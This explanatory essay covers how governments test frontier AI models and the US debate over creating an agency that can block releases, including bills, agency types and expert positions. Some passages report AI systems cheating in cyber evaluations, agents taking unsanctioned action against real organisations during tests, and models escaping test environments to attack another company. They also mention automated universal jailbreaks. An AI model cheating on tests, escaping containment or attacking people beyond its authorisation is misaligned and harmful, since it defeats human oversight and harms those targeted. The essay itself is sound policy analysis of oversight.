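# Government capacity to assess AI risk, and whether the United States needs another agency to do it

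## What assessing an AI model involves and which federal bodies could do it

Government assessment of AI risk means finding out how much harm an AI model could do and telling someone who can act on it. In the simplest case, a company is about to release a new model, and someone in government has to say how dangerous it is. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

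In the United States this task falls mainly to CAISI, a small testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in Britain to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both bodies test models and report what they find, but neither can stop a release. Americans have argued for years over whether that is enough. NPR reported in July 2023 that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a hearing seemed to agree on the need for a new agency with "teeth", while the Speaker of the House, Kevin McCarthy, was already pushing back.

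### The steps of an assessment

The basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes in detail how a government body runs evaluations. The institute has since refined its methods, but the paper is still a good guide to the work.

An evaluator first needs access to the model. Before release, the company holds the only copies, so it decides what an outsider may do with them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access also lets the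 evaluator examine some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine all the internals and fine-tune the model (train it further).

More access makes a test less likely to miss or exaggerate a dangerous ability, but it also creates risks for the company. An evaluator who sees those probabilities may be able to work out the model's size, which is a trade secret, and a leaked list of weak points in the safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. UK AISI asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model (one the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests), the ability to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model, and regular talks with the engineers who know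 the model best.

Evaluators next choose which risks to test for, since nobody can test for everything. UK AISI's 2024 list included help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on people and society such as manipulation, and the ability to act autonomously in ways that might limit human oversight. For each risk, evaluators try to map how an ability could lead to real harm, and they design the test around that path. If the worry is a novice with bad intentions, the prompts should read like a novice's. Testing for hacking takes more than one kind of task, because the institute found that a model's performance varied greatly from one cyber domain to another. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, evaluators use a harmless stand-in task and have to show that performance on it tracks performance on the real one.

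The tests themselves range from quick to very slow:

- Automated question sets, which a second AI model grades against experts' marking guides.
- Agent tasks, in which the model gets tools and has to finish a job of many steps, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system.
- Expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time probing the model by hand.
- Human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

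UK AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. Adding manual work takes one to two weeks, and full red teaming or uplift studies can take several weeks. The time that companies allow looks short by comparison. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. By the institute's estimate, that is enough time to run the automated tests but not to check and report the results properly. To save time, it writes and approves its experiments and drafts of its reports before it receives the model.

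Then the evaluator has to draw out the model's full ability, a step known as elicitation. A model that is asked a question once, without help, often does much worse than the same model with software tools, several attempts and a program that feeds its own work back to it. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look safer than it is. In 2026, UK AISI researchers found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use during a test changed its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. So a finding that a model cannot do a task applies only to the effort and computing budget used in the test.

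Scores can also be too high if evaluators tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for the test, or if models cheat. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testing can also cause harm. During what the institute described as a routine cyber evaluation that year, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened the security of its testing.

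Safeguards need a separate test, because a model that can help with something dangerous may still refuse. Evaluators look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, the harder question is whether a safeguard survives further training. The institute's October 2026 study of open-weight protein models found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked, but that the protection might not last once someone fine-tuned the model.

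A score of 70% on a chemistry test is hard to interpret without knowing what a chemist, a beginner or last year's model would score. UK AISI builds such baselines, and aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. The methods are still unsettled. CAISI published its first draft guidance on measuring uplift only on 24 November 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). In 2024 UK AISI thought the science was too new for an evaluation to certify that a model is safe, though its tests could give warning of danger.

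Last, the evaluator reports its findings. UK AISI aims to tell the developer before release, so that the company can still fix problems, and it also informs the government. It does not publish some results because they contain sensitive material. The findings give officials, in AISI's words, "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", though officials can intervene only if they have the legal power to do so.

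### The ladder of powers

Cars make a useful comparison. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crashes them into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes. For AI, the federal government has so far relied on companies' voluntary promises. Between a promise and a ban lie several powers that Congress could give to a public body, here in ascending order:

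| Power | What the body may do | A familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish guidance | Describe good practice, which companies may follow or ignore | NIST's voluntary standards |
| Test and advise | Evaluate models that companies agree to share, and report the findings | CAISI and UK AISI |
| Compel disclosure | Order a company to hand over test results, incident reports or other facts | Financial reports of listed companies |
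| Require an audit | Make a company submit to an outside examiner | The yearly audit of those companies' accounts |
| Require approval | Forbid a release until an authority permits it | New drugs |
| Order a withdrawal | Make a company pull back or repair a product already in use | Vehicle recalls |

CAISI already does much of the first. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, guides evaluators through setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. CAISI wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. The ninth is to notify the government, which a power to compel disclosure would make mandatory.

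The biggest step up in government power is from advising companies to compelling them. An advisory body depends on companies' consent, so if a company declines to share a model before release, the body cannot test it until the public has it too. Requiring approval before release, as licensing and preclearance do, also changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. The model stays off the market while doubt remains, whereas if the government can only order a withdrawal, the model stays in use until officials have made their case. Withdrawing an open-weight model may achieve very little, because people who have downloaded it keep their copies.

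UK AISI's caution about certification matters most for approval, because a licensing authority has to say yes or no, while an adviser can express uncertainty. This makes licensing harder but perhaps not unworkable, since the authority could ask for less than proof of safety. For example, it might require that the company ran certain tests and that no result crossed a set threshold.

A body can hold a higher power without holding every lower one. NHTSA can order a recall, but it does not approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars.

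### The kinds of federal body

The form of a body is a separate choice from its powers.

A cabinet department, such as Commerce or Energy, covers a broad field. The president nominates its secretary, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the secretary at any time.

Departments contain bureaus, which are specialised units under the secretary's authority. NIST, NHTSA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are all bureaus, but their powers differ greatly. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, while NIST mostly works on measurement and voluntary standards. CAISI is a unit within NIST.

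An independent agency is outside the departments. Several commissioners usually run it for fixed terms, and Congress passed laws to keep presidents from dismissing them at will. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, is set up this way.

Advisory and investigative boards find facts and make recommendations. The National Transportation Safety Board works out why a plane crashed and says what should change, but other agencies decide whether to change it. (Formally the board is an independent agency too. The categories overlap.)

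A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it. It works under a public regulator but is not itself a federal body. The usual example is FINRA, which oversees American brokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

*Paths to an AI Agency* (Kelly, 2024) examined the origins of four agencies in detail and nine more in brief, and found that the government tends to assemble agencies from existing units, often after a clear crisis. Large agencies were harder to set up, and an unclear scope could leave them confused about their job. Thirteen cases are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, a new AI agency would probably grow out of CAISI and related federal bodies, of which there are many. CAISI's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the Departments of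 Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as partners in its testing.

### CAISI and UK AISI

The title of that page is the centre's third name in about three years. The government set it up within NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki. In August 2024 it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It stayed within NIST. A few days earlier, Lutnick had said of its role that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

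The latest name change followed a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the new abbreviation, CAISSI. The older abbreviation, CAISI, is simpler and refers to the same body.

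CAISI is responsible for unclassified evaluations of what its web page calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements. It also assesses rival countries' models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In November ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, though it has continued to issue guidance documents.

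UK AISI dates its work from November 2023, when, by its account, governments and leading AI companies at the Bletchley Park summit recognised the importance of testing new models together. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, the institute is not a regulator, and the decision to release a model remains with the developer. The institute and its US counterpart have worked together under several names, from a joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to one of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

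### Four positions

By September 2026, after repeated grim warnings from the industry, the leaders of the House of Representatives had joined the argument. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson called on the companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded "decisive congressional action". Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile supported independent watchdogs, though that term could mean several different things.

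Those who want no new agency would leave the risks to companies, courts and existing regulators. Others want a federal agency that must approve every frontier model before its public release. Supporters of an expert advisory body would have the government test models and publish warnings, much as UK AISI does, but let developers decide whether to release a model. Some would have private auditors check models under the supervision of a public regulator.

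## The case against a new agency

Most opponents of a new agency accept that AI can do harm, but they argue that American law already covers most of that harm and that another regulator would add costs and delays without adding much knowledge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the case at length in 2023 for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group. They were responding to a Senate hearing that May, where senators and witnesses spoke favorably of creating a federal body to license powerful AI systems.

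Their essay predates CAISI, and some of its details are out of date, but it contains four independent arguments that people still make.

### What existing agencies can already do

Thierer and Chilson pointed out that the FDA, NHTSA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can already get unsafe products off the market, whether or not those products contain AI. The FTC and its state counterparts can pursue companies that deceive their customers. In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2024, Thierer also cited civil rights law and asked Congress to give these agencies "a chance to work before adding another federal bureaucracy". He acknowledged that they might need more money or training.

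Medical devices are the most demanding example of this. The FDA treats software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In April 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, a program that analyses photographs of a diabetic patient's retina so that an ordinary clinic can decide whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist without needing one to read the images. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, where it correctly identified 87.4% of those with significant disease and 89.5% of those without it. The FDA has since authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. Under a 2022 law, it can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, so the company need not apply again for each update the plan covers.

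NHTSA, by contrast, steps in once cars are on the road. In August 2021 it began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA had the power it needed, but it took more than two years to get this first remedy, and four months later it opened another investigation, to find out whether the update had worked.

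The FTC has the widest reach of the three, because the ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers most of the economy. In September 2024 it announced a case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits. The FTC also announced a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025 the FTC, by then under new leadership, cancelled its order against Rytr and cited President Trump's AI policy as a reason. How far general law is applied to AI depends on whether the people in charge want to use it, and the same would be true of a new agency's powers.

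This first argument holds up well for the cases it covers. Existing agencies could examine a retinal scanner, recall a car or stop a false advertisement without an AI regulator. In each case, though, the agency was dealing with a product sold for a known purpose.

### Risk depends on use

The second argument is about expertise. Thierer and Chilson start from the premise that Congress usually creates an agency to hand a problem to people who know more about it. AI has a common technical core, they wrote, but judging a use of AI requires knowledge of the field where people use it. Policing and music carry very different risks, and someone who understands neural networks may know nothing about either. An agency responsible for every use of AI would therefore have to become what they call "a shadow legislator", a small version of the whole government.

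The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, compares a single AI rulebook to one that covers both power stations and toasters. The argument also has some historical support, since the United States has never had a regulator for software or computers in general, and Thierer often points out that there is no Federal Computer Commission.

The case against a new agency has had considerable official support. According to NetChoice, a technology trade group, members of the House's bipartisan AI task force favoured gradual rules aimed at actual outcomes, with enough resources for existing agencies to adapt. The framework the Trump White House sent to Congress in March 2026 opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and, as the James Madison Institute noted with approval, called for oversight by sector.

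This objection is almost unanswerable against an agency with authority over all uses of AI, but much weaker against a body that deals only with frontier models and a short list of severe risks. Thierer and Chilson themselves granted that there may be "some advantage in collecting the technical expertise in one place", which is roughly why CAISI exists.

### Capture, delay and a crowded government

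Thierer and Chilson also expected a new regulator to end up serving the industry it regulated, a failure known as regulatory capture. Established companies help write the first rules, and the cost of complying is harder for a small rival to bear than for a large firm with a legal department, so large firms may welcome regulation. Thierer and Chilson remarked on how "chummy" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been with the senators at the 2023 hearing, and they thought developers of open-source models would be among the losers.

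Critics of a new agency argued that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal audit could be out of date before anyone finished it. They also argued that every required approval would give opponents of the technology another chance to delay it.

The Federalist Society essay's arguments about expertise and capture assume different kinds of agency. The first assumes an agency that regulates the whole economy, but the second assumes an industry regulator, the type its authors consider most prone to capture, and a new agency could hardly be both. An agency that dealt with a handful of frontier developers would run a real risk of capture, but it would not need any expertise in music. The FDA and NHTSA are also industry regulators, so the worry about capture counts against relying on them.

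In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer added a worry about politicians. He said that the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted towards "taking down Anthropic", and he warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". Anyone who shares that fear has a reason to avoid giving the executive branch more power over AI companies.

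The last of the four arguments is that the government already has many agencies. In 2023 Thierer and Chilson counted 2.1 million civilian workers, 50 independent commissions and more than 430 federal departments, many of which were already considering how AI affected their work. The count is a weak argument by itself, because it does not show whether any of those departments can test a frontier model. Thierer made a more useful suggestion in 2024, which was that Congress should take an inventory of existing capacity before building more.

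The argument is strongest against the largest proposals. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked it within days in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), objecting to a cabinet-level department, a pause on AI development with no fixed end, and prison sentences of up to 20 years. Someone could agree with all three objections and still support a testing body with a few hundred staff.

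### A model with no particular use

The main objection to relying on existing agencies is timing. Suppose a company has just trained a general model that can write contracts, plan laboratory work and find flaws in software, but has not yet released it or advertised it for any purpose.

The FDA has no device to review, because the company has not said that the model is for diagnosing or treating anyone, and NHTSA has no vehicle to regulate. The FTC could act if the company lied about its safety tests, and it can order companies to hand over information, but it has no standing duty to examine a new model before release. No sector regulator would have the job of finding out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

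The gap is wider still for models that a company uses only internally, since these may never become products. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) refers to recent incidents in which such models escaped their developers' testing environments. Kevin Frazier writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where one would expect to find the case against a new regulator, yet he says existing government institutions are "poorly equipped to evaluate" the risks from frontier models. In 2024, Thierer complained that AI policy dwelt on worst cases from "the dystopian plots of science fiction stories". Frazier grants that the recent incidents sound like science fiction but says the risks are real.

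One way to close the gap is to regulate the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. (Dean Ball wrote this before he joined the White House science office.) Congress could pass such a law and have an existing agency enforce it. The reply about timing therefore shows a gap in the existing agencies' current duties, but does not by itself prove the need for a new agency.

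### How opponents answer

Some would rely on companies and the courts. Speaker Mike Johnson called on the companies to regulate themselves and pointed to "existing guardrails", though he conceded that Congress might need to act. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has said he prefers "independent judges", which could mean courts or outside evaluators. An evaluator can examine a model before release, whereas a court usually acts only after someone who has been harmed sues. The prospect of a lawsuit may still make a company careful in advance, but less so if the damage could exceed what it could pay or if nobody could trace the harm to its model.

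Others would give the work to an existing body. The Washington Examiner's 2026 opinion piece *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* proposes that Congress write lasting principles into law and direct NIST to develop the tests and measurements. It still favors regulation focused on uses, but also calls for frontier developers to explain how they assess their systems' capabilities and monitor the risks.

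Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, would give the same institution a larger role. His *AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee* describes a bill under which CAISI would define the best safety practices for each category of risk and identify the models that meet them. Those models would gain protection from liability under state law for that category. Participation would be voluntary, but the reward could be large, and CAISI's judgement would begin to have legal effect.

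Frazier gives the most developed answer. He proposes that Congress charter several private evaluation bodies, each overseen by an agency that already has expertise in the field. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might oversee one for cyber risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for biological risks. CAISI would decide which models are capable enough to be covered and set a minimum standard of testing for all the evaluators. Either a federal agency would make any decision to block a model, or an independent agency would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

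This meets the objection about general models, since somebody would have the job of testing them. But it also gives up part of the original argument, because Frazier accepts that a "small class of questions" is hard to handle field by field and should rest with one technical body. He lists loss of control among the real risks, but his two examples of supervising agencies cover only cyber and biological risks, and it is hard to think of a department that already regulates AI systems escaping human control. There is also some tension between his view that existing institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate these risks and his confidence that sector agencies have the in-house expertise to supervise the evaluators.

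### Opposing an agency and opposing oversight

President Trump came closest to rejecting oversight outright. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he posted on 14 September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He had also dismissed the issue as a "hoax". But the same reporters wrote that he wanted sole authority to regulate AI, which is a claim about who should regulate companies, not a case for leaving them alone.

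His administration's conduct fits that reading better than the word "hoax" does. In May, according to the Civitas Institute, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that AI models might need to go through a process like the FDA's before public release. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier developers but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The think tank leans left and is critical of the president, but if it is right, the United States got something like licensing without a new agency or a vote in Congress. Two weeks after his post, Trump signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

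Cruz's position is less clear. His SANDBOX Act, first introduced in 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules, and the Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* describes it as a mechanism for broad deregulation. Yet Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in September 2026 that he was working with Cruz to reintroduce a bill Thune had written with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Kight and colleagues, that bill would require frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. Cruz may want fewer rules for most uses of AI but some supervision of the most capable models.

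Cato's scholars object mainly to licensing and to conflicting state laws. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) stood by four principles she had published in 2023, the first of which is to check whether existing regulation already covers a concern. She nevertheless welcomed a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as a sign that Congress was taking up its proper role, though she reserved judgement on the details. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft would move CAISI out of NIST, authorise $100 million a year for it and put it in charge of a system of outside audits. Opponents could fairly call the result a new agency, even if supporters described it as a reorganisation.

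Her colleague Juan Londono has made similar allowances. In October 2026, he wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrode state laws. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, he argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) that the threat of a presidential veto left room for a light-touch law that dealt with the core concerns. So by November Cato was open to the right federal statute.

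Thierer has moved less. He opposed a new regulator as firmly in September 2026 as he had in 2023, and by 2024 he was already asking Congress for a national policy that would override state laws. His institute, the R Street Institute, has made some concessions on substance. Its *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* (2025) suggests that Congress could consider model safety and transparency as part of a national law. Thierer doubts that Congress will pass one. In the institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), he predicted that the new Congress would spend its time on investigations and subpoenas, and that states would keep passing their own AI laws.

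## The case for an agency that can block a release

The best-known proposal for a licensing agency came from Sam Altman, at the May 2023 Senate hearing that prompted Thierer and Chilson's essay against the idea. Altman told senators that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by experts who work for neither the company nor the agency.

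Others proposed such an agency before Altman did. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, found proposals for an "FDA for AI" going back to 2017. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a legislative framework that would require developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. To keep the licence, developers would have to test models before release and report incidents.

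The bill the two senators introduced in 2025 dropped the independent body and gave its job to the Department of Energy. Most of the 2026 proposals also rely on existing departments. People can therefore want the government to be able to stop a release without wanting another agency, but Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want both. Sanders has called for a pause on AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is in place.

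### Harm that a recall cannot undo

The argument for blocking a release is that some harms are permanent. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but that does nothing about stolen data or a pathogen someone has already made with the model's help. Releasing a model and watching how people use it may therefore reveal a danger too late to prevent the harm. If a recall could undo the damage, that approach would often be better, since a month of real use reveals more than a month in a laboratory.

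The value of a review depends heavily on its quality. Suppose that one frontier model in a thousand would lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion, and that a one-month review would catch half of these dangerous models. The expected damage is $1 billion per model, and the review prevents half of it, so the review is worth having if a month's delay costs society less than $500 million. But if the reviewers catch only one dangerous model in a hundred, the average benefit falls to $10 million, and the delay is as long as before. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, but they show that a terrible possible outcome justifies a review only if the reviewers are good enough at finding dangerous models.

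Supporters add that companies are racing one another. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lawmakers behind three state laws, describes AI labs racing to build ever more powerful systems and calls recent reports of agents hacking real companies a "warning shot". A developer that holds a model back for three months of extra testing may lose customers to one that does not. Even if every developer might prefer that all of them waited, none wants to wait alone. A rule that binds them all keeps careful developers from losing customers to less careful ones.

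In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that companies can regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should." But a company may want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to go first. Johnson has a stronger argument when he says that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Countries are also reluctant to slow down first, and Congress can bind only one of them. An American approval rule would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights, so it could delay an irreversible harm of that kind but perhaps not prevent it.

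The remaining argument is that companies can ignore advice or decline to ask for it. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders. They welcomed the companies' promises of more transparency but said these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory safety standards written by the government and for compulsory independent audits.

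Requiring approval for release leaves a gap, because a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). One of the models was unreleased. A law that required approval for public release would not have applied, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. Markus Anderljung and colleagues had allowed for this in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which suggested a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and "potentially to develop it as well". A development licence would reach much further into a company's daily work, and an official would have to grant it before there was a finished model to test.

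### What the bills would allow

The proposals in Congress differ a good deal in what officials could do, and some that sound like licensing are not.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | When officials would step in | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Under negotiation | Before release | Block certain models judged unsafe |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Before deployment | Test models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply |
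| Warner's two bills | The National Security Agency and a risk board at NIST (July), an AI Safety Board (September) | 21 days before release (July), 45 days (September) | Under the July bill, examine the model and give advice, with fines for companies that withhold it |
| Lieu and Moran bill | Department of Homeland Security | In an emergency | Order a company to shut down or limit a model |
| Sanders and Casar bill | A new cabinet-level department | During development | Enforce a pause and a ban on superintelligence |
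| FRONTIER Act, July version | Department of Commerce | At or before deployment, and after incidents | Require reports, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

The draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar comes closest to what Altman described. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the negotiations, since the senators had published no text. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some of the most advanced models, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

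Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a much more detailed plan in July. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a copy of each frontier model at least 21 days before release. The copy would include the software needed to run the model and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. This is far more than an evaluator with black-box access gets. A new board at NIST would work out which abilities make a model dangerous enough to be covered. Government bodies would choose some of the board's members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts. Some of these experts would come from AI developers, and they would have to stay out of votes that directly benefited their employers.

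Yet the NSA could not block a release. As the law firm King & Spalding points out, the bill does not require approval before release or compel a company to fix what the NSA finds. The NSA would send the developer security guidance, which the bill calls voluntary. The bill's main change is to make access compulsory, whereas the White House's Executive Order 14409 lets companies choose whether to submit a model for cybersecurity testing, up to 30 days before they plan to release it. Under the bill, a developer that failed to hand over its model would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, though the Attorney General would first have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and provide the access.

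Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release. The extra time is useful because 21 days might be enough for full red teaming or an uplift study but would leave the developer little time to respond.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would also require companies to take part in testing but not to achieve a particular result, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful systems, and a company could not deploy such a system without taking part. Hawley told Roll Call that he thought the administration was already doing some of this informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

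Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, took a different approach in the bill they introduced on 23 July, days after the OpenAI incident became public. Developers of the most powerful models would need a working "kill switch" or face penalties of up to $2 million a day. If humans lost control of a model, or in certain other emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to shut it down or limit it, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring the order. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Depending on those rules, the orders might apply to models still in testing, which a rule about public release would not cover. But a shutdown order can only limit harm that has already begun, and it would not help with copies outside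 the company's control.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants a kill switch too, but one that the companies control (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). This would ensure that a company could stop its model, but it would not help if the company and the government disagreed about whether to stop it.

In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have concentrated on disclosure. The July version of their FRONTIER Act would require public reports on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks, and confidential reports to the government about critical safety incidents, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026). Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Trahan has defended giving the work to Commerce, where the public can watch it, over having it "buried inside the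 national security apparatus". That is a fair objection to relying on the NSA, although the NSA has better facilities than most of the government for keeping a copied model secret.

### Appeals

The value of a power to block releases may depend on how appeals work. The Senate draft would send disputes to federal court. Even if a statute did not mention appeals, a company could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, and argue that the agency had acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers.

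A lawsuit can easily take a year, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. If the block stays in force during the case, a company that wins has still lost most of the model's commercial value. If the judge suspends the block, the company can release the model, and an open-weight model can't be recalled whatever the court later decides. A workable law would need a fast procedure and a clear rule on whether the block stays in force during the case. Judges would also need evidence they could assess, some of it secret. Warner's July bill avoids most of these difficulties only because it gives the government no power to refuse a release.

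### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed none of these bills when senators left Washington at the end of September 2026. On 29 September, Warner had asked the Senate to pass his 45-day bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner's July bill had gone to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

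The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had also stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that the committee could now take up the bill only in the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill had been before the same committee since September 2025, and its sponsors were pressing for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter to congressional leaders: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Lieu was still seeking support for his shutdown bill in mid-September.

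Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes a light-touch approach and has called for independent testing. In October she set out six principles for governing catastrophic AI risks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto any that pass. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

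### The comparison with drug approval

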